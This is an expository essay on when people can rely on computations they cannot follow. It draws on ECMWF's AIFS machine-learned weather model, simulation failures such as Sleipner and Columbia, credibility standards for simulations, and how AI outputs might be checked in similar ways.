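In February 2025 ECMWF began issuing forecasts from a second model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network fitted to decades of past weather. It contains no equations for how air moves. It is opaque in a way that a simulation is not, because its parameters do not represent anything a meteorologist would recognise, such as friction or the heat released by condensation. Nobody can test its order of accuracy, because it does not approximate the solution of a stated equation. ECMWF accepted AIFS mainly on its scores, which are calculated in the same way as those of ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

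### Learning from old analyses

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of AIFS Single, the version that makes one forecast at a time. The network receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, including wind, temperature and humidity at 13 levels, and calculates the state six hours ahead. The training program compares this forecast with what happened and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the squared error. It made 260,000 such adjustments using the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2022.

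To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as the next input. A ten-day forecast needs 40 steps, and an error in an early step carries over into all the later ones. The developers therefore added a second phase of training, in which the model forecast up to three days ahead from its own output. The model produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

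AIFS still relies on physics indirectly, through ERA5 and through the analysis that ECMWF makes with the IFS to start each forecast. Most learned models depend on such analyses, although the first models that forecast directly from measurements are emerging (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*).

Training on squared error also causes blurring, because a blurred forecast avoids the double penalty for putting a storm in the wrong place. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain how the ensemble version avoids this. During training, the network makes two forecasts from the same start with different random noise, and the program scores the pair with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For forecasts x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, a common form of the score is

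½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Lower scores are better, so the last term favours forecasts that differ. Suppose a town is equally likely to get 40 millimetres of rain or none. Two blurred forecasts of 20 millimetres always score 20. Two forecasts each set at random to 0 or 40 millimetres score 10 on average, so training now favours distinct, plausible storms.

### A second model beside the first

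The first learned models to rival physics-based forecasts came from technology companies in 2022 and 2023, among them NVIDIA's FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. ECMWF ran a test version of its own learned model, AIFS, four times a day from October 2023 and published the forecasts. AIFS Single became operational on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version on 1 July. ECMWF still runs its physics-based model, the IFS, and describes the AIFS models as a complement to it. It also runs several companies' models every day to compare their scores.

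The second version of AIFS, launched in May 2026, added forecasts of waves and snow cover. ECMWF (2026) reports that AIFS Single now does better on both than the upgraded physics model. Before the launch, developers compared the new version with the old one on twice-daily forecasts from January to March. ECMWF's *Scorecard* covers 11 regions and ten lead times, and scores the forecasts against both analyses and direct measurements.

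In the centre's latest evaluation, Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15% smaller than the IFS's for most variables. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which gives an extra half day to a day of warning. The committee of member countries added that learned models' forecasts change less from one run to the next. It also noted that the skill of AIFS and similar models fell slightly over the previous year, possibly because the weather was harder to predict.

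Models with good average scores still had some odd faults. The test version of AIFS often predicted negative rain, and sometimes predicted more convective rain (rain from rising warm air) than total rain. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer to the network that turns negative amounts into zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction of the total. This removed the impossible values and also improved the forecasts, probably because the network no longer had to produce exactly zero on every dry day. Lang and Magnusson list other faults in the first ensemble version, such as traces of rain in deserts and occasional false cold spells around the Red Sea after the first week.

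### Wind at 9,246 weather stations

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared AIFS and IFS ensemble forecasts of wind ten metres above the ground with measurements from 9,246 stations between mid-September and the end of November 2025. The CRPS of AIFS was about 4% worse than that of the IFS at lead times from one to fifteen days. AIFS's coarser grid may be part of the reason, since its cells are about 30 kilometres wide, compared with about nine for the IFS. Lang and Magnusson had also found the IFS better at predicting wind at this height at stations.

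Both ensembles did worse than a very simple forecast, which treated the station's last 50 measurements as if they were 50 runs. But weather services usually correct a model's raw output before passing it on. When Kocsis and Baran corrected each ensemble using its errors over the previous 60 days, both beat the simple forecast up to day 11. The IFS kept only a small advantage over AIFS. With the better correction method, this advantage was statistically significant mainly in the first four days.

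ECMWF's committee had concluded the opposite, that AIFS is better at forecasting ten-metre wind, especially over Europe. An earlier test by the developers of AIFS, covering February to September 2024, also favoured it in the tropics and the northern hemisphere, but not further south. Kocsis and Baran point out that this test used a different period and different stations. ECMWF replaced both models in May 2026, so these results don't show which is better now. A harbour master would do better to compare the current models' wind forecasts at the harbour than to rely on a global average.

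### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

Learned models are now clearly better than physics-based ones at predicting where tropical cyclones will go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested two Google DeepMind ensembles, GenCast and the newer FGN, on cyclones around the world in 2025. It turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and measured the probability the map gave to the place the storm reached. FGN scored better than the physics-based IFS ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. The comparison leaves out 12 other storms because too few runs contained a recognisable cyclone, and it does not count predicted cyclones that never formed.

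Both learned models underpredicted peak winds for the first several days, while the average error of the IFS stayed below 10%. Cyclone winds are also too weak in ERA5, which may be the source of the learned models' error. Further training on ECMWF's more detailed operational analyses has not removed it. Haiden and Chevallier report the same pattern for AIFS, which predicts cyclone positions better than the IFS but has larger errors in strength, and evacuation planning depends on both.

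A model can also predict storm tracks well on average but fail on unusual ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023. FGN may have overcome this weakness, but its 90% success rate does not show that it has, because most storms do not turn suddenly.

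### Weather beyond the record

A network fitted to past weather might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in the record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records, about 163,000 for heat, 33,000 for cold and 53,000 for wind. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these cases came from far fewer separate events.

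Most of the learned models had smaller errors than ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast across all the weather of 2020. For record-breaking weather, though, the physics forecast was better at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

But scoring only the cases in which a record fell rewards exaggeration, as it did for the "extremist" in Lerch and colleagues' simulation. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared several scores on the records of 2022. Suppose the local record is 40 degrees. A forecaster who predicts 39 when the temperature reaches 41 has missed a record, and one who predicts 41 when it reaches 39 has raised a false alarm. Two of the scores treat these errors very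 differently:

| Score | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, only when a record fell | 4 | not counted |
| Squared error weighted towards records | 1 | 3 |

The physics model tended to do best on the first kind of score and the learned models on weighted ones. The learned models' errors were mostly missed records, while the physics model's were mostly false alarms. The weighted score is fairer, but it counts a false alarm as three times as bad as a miss, and a health service preparing for a heatwave might disagree.

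Much of the problem comes from forecasting a single number. A model trained on squared error predicts roughly the average of the possible outcomes, and that average rarely breaks a record even when some of the outcomes would. These forecasts may still contain useful information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that after every model received the same statistical correction, GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

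Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every run of the physics-based IFS ensemble. The share was 9 to 17% for FGN and 11 to 21% for GenCast, both machine-learning models. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than that of the IFS. A standard statistical correction to the IFS ensemble cut its share to 9 to 16%, but improved its Brier score by only 14%, because the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

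In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts at thresholds increasingly far past the old records. Four learned ensembles beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold at almost every margin and lead time, but their advantage on wind shrank at larger margins and longer lead times. The choice of reference data also affected the results, and in a test of single forecasts it could reverse the ranking. That choice may partly explain why Wessel and colleagues found that the IFS ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones.

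So newer ensembles seem to have largely overcome the failure on temperature records. However, these were local records, so the training data may include similar temperatures from other places. For example, 40°C is extraordinary in London but not in Seville, and the data cover both cities.

### Storms that the model had never seen

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test by retraining FourCastNet without the roughly one quarter of its data that contained tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. As a control, they trained another version without a random quarter of the data, but kept the strong storms. They tested the versions on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest class, from 2018 to 2023.

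The central pressure in these storms fell below 970 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The control and a version trained on all the data predicted the strengthening fairly well. In the version trained without strong storms, the predicted pressure barely fell below 980. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. A few runs reached 970, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

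The usual scores did not reveal this. All the versions had similar errors for global weather, and the version without strong storms predicted cyclone tracks about as well as the full one. Its output would have looked to a forecaster like an ordinary moderate storm.

Removing strong storms from only one ocean did less harm. A version trained without strong western Pacific storms still matched the full version on 3 of the 13 storms there. FourCastNet could apparently generalize from similar storms elsewhere, but it could not generalize from weak storms to strong ones. The 2025 results for GenCast and FGN don't show whether newer models can generalize from weak storms to strong ones, because their training data included strong storms.

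### Does a learned model behave like the atmosphere?

Researchers can also study a learned model by disturbing it, much as they would a simulation. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) added local disturbances to Pangu-Weather in four standard experiments. The disturbances developed and spread in a physically realistic way, although Hakim and Masanam had expected each one to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented it. This is stronger evidence than another good score because the disturbances were very different from any pattern in the training data, as Sun and colleagues point out.

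Other physical tests went less well. In Sun and colleagues' forecasts, wind and pressure were out of balance within about 200 kilometres of a cyclone's centre, even when the model had trained on all the data. Newer models seem better. Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast and FGN reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure in ECMWF's analyses, after allowing for the models' bias in cyclone strength.

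Blurring has also largely disappeared from the newer ensembles. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran several of them from one starting date in June 2021. AIFS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 had realistic amounts of energy in small-scale winds, which earlier models had underestimated. The movement of energy from small scales to large ones was still wrong, and in AIFS and GenCast too much energy built up at the smallest scales.

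No machine-learning weather model has yet passed the test of how tiny errors grow. In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow extremely fast at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In 2023, according to LMU Munich, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that these errors grew far too slowly in Pangu-Weather, so the model would greatly overestimate how predictable the weather is. They later tested more models and report in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026) that none reproduced this rapid growth in a physically consistent way, and that where errors did grow quickly at first, the cause was numerical noise. Chen and colleagues found that the newer ensembles also reproduce this early growth poorly.

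This flaw may be part of the reason the forecasts are so good. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that because the training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, a network can learn how these motions usually affect larger ones without reproducing their rapid error growth. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grew much more like they do in a physics model, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Part of that drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps, which gives the model's own errors more chances to build up. But they found the same pattern in a much simpler chaotic system, where a network trained on all the system's variables at the finest time step had realistic error growth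 and forecasts about seven times worse than those of a network trained on coarser data.

The slow growth of tiny errors hardly matters for next week's forecast, because errors in today's measurements are much larger. But it would matter to a government deciding whether to pay for better weather satellites. If officials used a learned model to estimate how much further ahead they could forecast with more precise measurements, the estimate could be far too optimistic.

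### Why ECMWF could accept it

ECMWF could use AIFS before settling these physical questions because it could check the forecasts against new weather every day. AIFS had made real-time forecasts for 16 months by the time it became operational. The IFS was forecasting the same days, so a month of easily predicted weather could not make AIFS look better than the IFS. Without that comparison, even thousands of scores would not have shown whether AIFS was good enough to use.

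Daily scoring is much less informative about rare events. Sun and colleagues had only 20 Category 5 storms from six years, and a model could fail on all of them with little effect on its average score. The IFS is still running, which helps in these cases because a forecaster can take a cyclone's likely position from AIFS and check its strength against the IFS. The first operational version of AIFS had a fault in its rain forecasts that ECMWF did not correct until August 2025, six months after launch. Users had the IFS forecasts throughout.

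The IFS is only a partly independent check on AIFS, because both models start from ECMWF's analyses and a bad analysis can spoil both forecasts. Running several learned models may not help much either, since Zhang and colleagues found that they tend to fail on the same records. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the IFS "indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system. If ECMWF retired the IFS to save computing time, it would also need another way to produce the analyses that AIFS starts from.

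## Failures in use and audits of how simulations are made

A weather centre finds out within days that a forecast was wrong, but engineers who use a simulation to design one large structure may not discover an error in the simulation until they put the structure under load. If the structure fails, investigators can often work out which check would have caught the error.

### The platform that sank in a fjord

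Sleipner A was a North Sea gas platform designed to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. On 23 August 1991, the builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord so that they could float the deck over it. A wall gave way about five metres short of the planned depth. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke up. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million.

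The base was a cluster of 24 large chambers. Seawater filled the small triangular gaps between them, so the walls around the gaps had to withstand the full water pressure at that depth. The designers calculated the forces with finite element analysis, which divides a structure into a grid of small pieces, much as the bar program divides the bar into cells. Their grid was too coarse around the gaps. According to the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, the analysis understated the shear stress, which tends to make one part of a wall slide past another, by 47%. The real stress was therefore about 1.9 times the calculated stress, more than a safety factor of 1.5 could cover. Repeating the analysis on a finer grid would probably have exposed the error.

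Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the operator's inquiry and the builder's own both blamed errors in this analysis. Collins and Vecchio, whom the design firm hired to study the failure, also found that the Norwegian concrete code's formula greatly overestimated the wall's strength. According to the formula, the wall would fail under 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65. The design required 105 metres, the planned 70 times the safety factor. If the figure of 120 already assumes the correct shear stress, the wall would have passed the design check even with a perfect grid. The design firm had an interest in sharing the blame with the code, but Ivar (1997), writing for SINTEF, also names two errors, the faulty analysis and a poor arrangement of the reinforcing steel.

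The engineers checked by hand the places that their software picked out as critical, after it had examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred loads. Both errors made this wall look safe, so the software did not pick it out. The manual check therefore depended on the calculation it was supposed to test. The project's formal quality assurance also missed both errors.

The team designed the replacement by hand, using pre-computer methods, and had built most of it by the time new computer results arrived. The replacement floated successfully in April 1993. When Collins and Vecchio simulated the original wall with better software, their first run gave a failure depth of 62 metres. This is close to the actual depth of 65 metres, but they already knew that figure.

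### Foam 400 times too large

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle *Columbia* 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers had about two weeks to judge whether the shuttle could return safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how they used Crater, a formula for how deep a piece of debris goes into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Leaving out the terms for the strength and density of the materials, it is

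p ∝ d × (L/d)^0.45 × (V − V*)^(2/3)

Here p is the depth, d and L are the diameter and length of the debris, V is its speed into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. Anyone can evaluate this formula with a calculator, so the problem was not that the calculation was hard to inspect.

Testers had fired pieces of up to 3 cubic inches at single tiles. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. Crater had been tested for diameters up to 2 inches, but the analysis used 6 inches. For debris of the same shape and speed, tripling the diameter triples the calculated depth, but nobody had checked that the formula still held at that size.

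Crater calculated damage deeper than the tile was thick, which suggested that hot gas could burn into the wing. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces, and because it ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true, but neither showed what a piece 400 times larger would do. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but he did not consult the more experienced engineers who had previously done this work.

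The foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon instead of tiles. The analysts had a similar formula for this material, fitted to tests with ice in 1984. It implied that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would break through, and one of the paths they considered led to an impact at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that 21 degrees would be safe. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the leading edge again.

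*Columbia* broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. According to Spaceflight Now, the board found that the foam critically damaged the leading edge and that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for judging such damage.

The analysts were using both formulas far outside the conditions for which they had been validated, so neither warning was reliable. They treated this uncertainty mainly as a reason to set the warnings aside, when it was a better reason to inspect the wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the shuttle in orbit, which might have shown whether the wing was damaged, but managers declined to request them. The managers never got a full account of the assumptions behind the analysis.

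### A reversed sign in five papers

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structure of two proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. The group worked out the structures from X-ray measurements of crystals. A program written in the laboratory swapped the two measurements in each pair, which reversed the sign of the small difference between them. The error produced a mirror image of the real structure, and the group fitted an ordinary protein into it.

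In 2006 another group published a structure that conflicted with Chang's, and he retracted all five papers. Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio* reports that other papers had cited the five 729 times. One specialist told her that he had known the first structure was wrong but could not prove why. Third Bit's *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) quotes the biologist Gregory Petsko, who wrote that some scientists had been unable to publish correct results because their results seemed to contradict Chang's.

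Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, investigated how the mistake went unnoticed. Using measurements of two other proteins, he deliberately reversed the sign and processed the data with standard software. The usual quality statistics were almost the same with and without the error. In a sharp image, the mirrored structure clearly does not fit a real protein, but Chang's images were too blurred to show this. Running the faulty program on sharp data from a well-known protein would probably have revealed the mistake.

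The *free R factor*, which measures how badly a structure fits measurements held back from the fitting, was high. This was a warning, but the group attributed it to disorder in the crystal. For one protein they fitted 16 copies of the structure at once, which lowered the free R factor by seven percentage points but mostly gave a wrong model more freedom to match the data. They also left out weak measurements and chose the held-back measurements in a way that made them less independent of the rest. Jeffrey concludes that getting the statistic into a publishable range seems to have mattered more to the group than checking the structure against the image.

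### Rating the work behind a simulation

A manager given a finished result can't easily tell which checks the team made. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, proposed rating the work on six elements, each from 0 to 3. Level 0 means the team relied on judgment alone, and level 3 means it made thorough checks and had independent experts review them.

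Suppose an engineer wants to use the heated-bar program to approve a steel part for a furnace at 600 degrees. The ratings might be:

| Element | What the engineer has done | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Treated the part as a simple line of cells | 1 |
| Physics | Used the heat equation, with a heat-loss coefficient fitted to similar bars | 1 |
| Code verification | Managed the code formally, shown second-order accuracy and had a colleague review the tests | 2 |
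| Solution verification | Run the program on one grid | 0 |
| Validation | Compared results with bars in boiling water | 1 |
| Uncertainty | Made one run with the best guess for each input | 0 |

If the furnace's owner requires level 2 throughout, only code verification passes. The engineer should start with a finer grid, because the rules cap the ratings for validation and uncertainty at two levels above the lower of the two verification ratings. Even excellent experiments in the furnace could not raise validation to 3 while solution verification is at 0, because nobody would know how much the grid had affected the comparison between simulation and experiment.

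The average rating is 0.8, but Oberkampf and colleagues advise against averaging, which they compare to working out a chain's strength by averaging the strengths of its links. They recommend giving the lowest, average and highest ratings together if managers insist on a summary.

A higher rating doesn't mean the prediction is more accurate, although Oberkampf and colleagues found that users commonly read it that way. If the engineer repeats the run with a range of heat-loss coefficients, the uncertainty rating rises to 1. The best estimate is no more accurate, but the owner now has some idea of how wrong it could be.

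### Matching the evidence to the harm

Mullins tells Sandia's engineers that the evidence they need depends on the decision and the risk if it is wrong. Two published standards apply the same principle. One is NASA-STD-7009, which NASA developed after the loss of *Columbia* and issued in interim form in 2006 and in full in 2008. It rates a simulation on eight factors, including its record of past use and the qualifications of the people running it. The standard also requires analysts to warn decision-makers when they have used a model outside its limits. This rule would have required a warning about Crater, though managers would still have had to act on it.

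The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for medical devices, in 2018. Under the standard, the support a simulation needs depends on how much a decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Suppose a simulation indicates that the metal frame of an artificial heart valve will not crack. If the manufacturer also tests hundreds of frames in the laboratory, the simulation needs less support than if it replaces those tests.

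This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but somebody has to judge the possible harm in advance. Many people at NASA had long believed that foam could not seriously damage the wing's leading edge. Anyone who believed this would have asked for little evidence about such damage.

### Whether good procedure gives correct results

Sandia reviewed its rating scheme after several years of use. Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, found that teams applied the scheme inconsistently and that the ratings seemed to have little effect. They revised it and tried the new version on four weapons projects. The teams said it improved communication and made them think about testing and uncertainty, but some feedback called it "too complicated, too subjective" and questioned how each item was connected to credibility.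 People had disliked being graded, so the revised version dropped the word "maturity" from its levels.

These complaints point to a more general problem with checklists. A team can raise its rating by producing documents without finding any errors. Kelly, Rider and colleagues reply in *I Don’t Wanna Grow Up...Stuck at Predictive Capability Maturity Model Level Zero* that the ratings organise evidence for experts and do not replace their judgment. Without that evidence, decision-makers have to rely on faith in the modeller or the software. A full list also shows when a team has carefully tuned one part of a model but neglected the rest.

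The reply is a good defence of low ratings. A 0 for solution verification means that nobody knows the grid error, which is useful for a manager to know whatever the error turns out to be. A high rating is harder to interpret, as Sleipner's quality assurance shows. An obvious test would be to rate teams before a blind contest, such as Sandia's on tearing metal, and see whether the highly rated teams predict better. Hills and colleagues relied on feedback from participants, which can show that people found the scheme helpful but not that their predictions improved.

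Auditors can also check how much of the software has been tested. In Mullins's example, a heat-transfer program's tests covered 68% of the relevant features, but only 36% when the count also included pairs of features. This kind of check gives a more specific warning than a rating because developers can use it to see which tests to add.

Pipitone and Easterbrook (2012), in *Assessing climate model software quality*, counted the faults that developers had reported or fixed in three climate models. Relative to their size, the models had far fewer of these faults than well-known open-source programs. This is mildly reassuring, but a low count can also mean that few people were looking. A popular open-source program has many users who report crashes, whereas a fault that makes a simulated climate slightly too warm may look like a weakness in the physics, and modellers may tune it away. The number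 of faults is also a poor guide to the damage they do, since Chang blamed about ten lines of code for the loss of five papers.

### The errors that nobody reports

People investigated these three cases because a platform sank, a shuttle broke up and a rival group published a better structure. Nobody investigates in the same way when a simulation is wrong but the design has strength to spare. Sleipner's designers used software developed for earlier platforms of the same type. Those platforms may have had similar errors in their calculations and survived because their walls were thicker or had more steel.

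Successful uses rarely get a report, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from accidents. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the decisive mistake look more obvious than it was. For *Columbia*, they could single out the one path that led to the leading edge, while the engineers had considered 15 possible impact regions and angles, 12 of which involved the tiles.

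## Which of these kinds of evidence AI outputs can have

The record of computer simulation includes the sinking of Sleipner as well as the daily weather forecast, so it can't justify trusting every calculation that nobody can follow. It may still be a precedent for trusting some AI outputs. The argument goes like this:

1. People are right to rely on some simulations whose steps nobody can follow.
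2. They are right because of evidence from outside the calculation, such as tests with known answers, experiments and scored forecasts.
3. AI outputs can have the same kinds of evidence.
4. So people could be right to rely on AI outputs that nobody can follow.

The conclusion only follows if the evidence for an AI output can also be about as strong as the evidence for a good simulation.

### Trusting a process without following it

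Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend the first two steps with their theory of *computational reliabilism*. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. One good cup of espresso may be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. In the same way, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, even though they can't check its steps.

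Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak by itself and verification and validation stronger, but don't say how to measure the difference. Their example of agreement is two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed populations linked by travel. The two put the peak at nearly the same time, though the second had 5 to 10% more people infected. But both used the same initial conditions, so an error in those conditions could have shifted both peaks.

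Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process that produced their belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that scientists must be able to give reasons for trusting their checks, and reasons for trusting those reasons. They admit they can't say where this chain ends. It ends with thermometer and rain gauge readings for weather forecasts. The chain for an aged warhead ends with explosions of new warheads before 1992, which is why people still argue about aged ones.

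A process can also be reliable for one job and not another. ECMWF's forecasts for the next few days are excellent, but its forecast for the 2024 hurricane season was far too high. So the precedent supports relying on a particular kind of result, not on everything the same process produces.

### Whether the equations matter

Simulations usually start from equations that scientists had tested long before anyone wrote the program. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with machine learning, which finds relationships in data that may not be causal. If a laboratory always heated its thickest bars longest, a network trained on the results might predict from a bar's thickness that it is hot, even if it was heated only briefly.

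Durán and Formanek reply that well-grounded theory is "at best, only necessary" for trusting a simulation. The failed fusion predictions at Livermore show that it isn't sufficient. But if it is necessary, the argument from precedent fails, because learned systems lack such theory.

The learned weather models suggest that theory isn't always necessary, since ECMWF accepted one mainly on its scores. The lack of physical equations is therefore a weak objection to a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but it is a strong one when a model has to predict conditions that nobody has measured. Energy is conserved at 600 degrees just as it is at 100, but there is no comparable reason to trust a network at 600 degrees if it was fitted to measurements below 100.

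The kinds of evidence available also depend on what the AI produces. If an AI writes a program that solves the heat equation, the program's results are based on that equation just as much as if a person had written the code.

### Five outputs

| AI output | How people can check it | What is hardest to check |
|---|---|---|
| Daily weather forecast | Compare it with measurements | Rare storms |
| Simulation program | Run it on problems with known answers | Whether its equations fit the real system |
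| Design for a new alloy | Make the alloy and test it | How it will last for decades |
| Research conclusion | Check the proof or repeat the study | Claims about events that happened once |
| Thirty-year policy plan | Score its early predictions | Whether it was better than the alternatives |

The alloy is a good case for the argument because a machine that pulls a sample until it breaks gives the same reading whoever designed the alloy. But if an AI proposes 1,000 alloys and the engineer tests each one once, the best reading will probably be partly luck, so she should test the leading candidates again. She also needs 299 successful tests in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one part in 100 will fail. And a month of laboratory tests can't directly show how the alloy will corrode over thirty years.

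Research conclusions vary the most in the evidence they can have. If the conclusion is a theorem with a formal proof, a program can check every step, and people need only make sure that the theorem means what they think it means. If the conclusion is that a drug lowers blood pressure, another team can run a new trial. If it explains why a particular war began, nobody can rerun the events, so historians have to judge the AI's sources and reasoning as they would a colleague's.

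The policy plan has the weakest evidence. Suppose an AI draws up a thirty-year plan for a country's pensions. Officials can check its predictions of wages and births after two years, but good short-range forecasts are weak evidence for long-range ones. They could also test how well an AI plans from 1995, using a model trained only on text from before then. If the training text included what happened later, the test would not be blind, and neither is a climate model's fit to the twentieth century. Even after thirty years, officials will have seen the results of only one plan and won't know how another would have turned out. Agreement between several AI models is also weak evidence, because they often share errors.

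Officials could follow Parker's advice about doubtful models and use the AI for a less demanding task, such as listing ways their own plan could fail. They can check each item on the list separately.

### Testing a program that nobody has read

The simulation program deserves a closer look because it can be long and unreadable and still face a strict test. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a program that calculates the settled temperatures in a bar whose conductivity k changes along its length. The equation is

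d/dx (k dT/dx) + Q = 0

where Q is the heat supplied at each point. The engineer uses a manufactured solution, which means that she invents the answer first. She chooses T = sin x, on a bar from x = 0 to x = 1, with k = 1 + x. Putting these into the equation gives the heat that would produce that answer:

Q = (1 + x) sin x − cos x

She gives the program k, Q and the temperatures at the two ends, and compares its result in the middle of the bar with sin 0.5. The middle column shows the errors a correct second-order program would give. The last column shows the errors from a program with a plausible mistake, which is that it multiplies k by the curvature of the temperature. That is right only if k is the same everywhere.

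| Distance between grid points | Error, correct program | Error, faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000072 | 0.074 |
| 0.05 | 0.000018 | 0.074 |
| 0.025 | 0.0000045 | 0.074 |

The correct program's error falls by a factor of four each time, while the faulty program's error doesn't fall. The engineer can see this without reading the code, and the test works the same way on a program of a million lines, as long as it exercises the options she plans to use.

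She shouldn't let the same AI work out Q. If it repeats its mistake, it will get Q = (1 + x) sin x, and the faulty program will then reproduce sin x with second-order accuracy and pass. She should derive Q herself or with algebra software, and choose the invented answer after the program is finished, so that nobody can have fitted the program to the test. Even if the program passes, she needs to compare its results with a real bar to find out whether this is the right equation.

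### Standards for learned models

A neural network that predicts the bar's temperatures directly is harder to test in this way. Jakeman and colleagues explain that most neural networks have no known rate at which the error should shrink. There is also no general rule for enlarging a network as the data grow, and the error often levels off because training has found only a mediocre solution. An error that stops falling may therefore be normal in a network, although it would reveal a mistake in an ordinary program.

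They offer 16 recommendations, grouped under defining the problem, verification, validation and what they call continuous credibility building. Several adapt methods from simulation. Developers should train the network repeatedly with different data samples and random starting points, and report how much the error varies. They can also use the closest equivalent to a manufactured solution, which is to generate artificial data from a network whose parameters they know and check whether training recovers those parameters or the same predictions.

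Developers usually test a network on data held back from training, but Jakeman and colleagues call this insufficient because it doesn't show how the error depends on the amount of data or the size of the network. They also want developers to say where each kind of evidence applies. For example, scientists might calibrate a model of Greenland's Humboldt Glacier with the speed of the ice surface, validate it against the past decade's movement of the line where the glacier begins to float, and then use it to predict ice loss by 2100, with less evidence available at each stage.

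The recommendations are meant to start a discussion. They cover models of physical systems, so they wouldn't help much with the pension plan. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which wrote the V&V 20 and V&V 40 standards, has also set up a subcommittee, VVUQ 70, on machine learning in engineering models.

One recommendation is to compare a learned model with the best alternative, which researchers have often failed to do. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed a learned model solved equations related to fluid flow faster or better than standard methods. In 60 of them (79%), the standard method was weak or the comparison was unfair.

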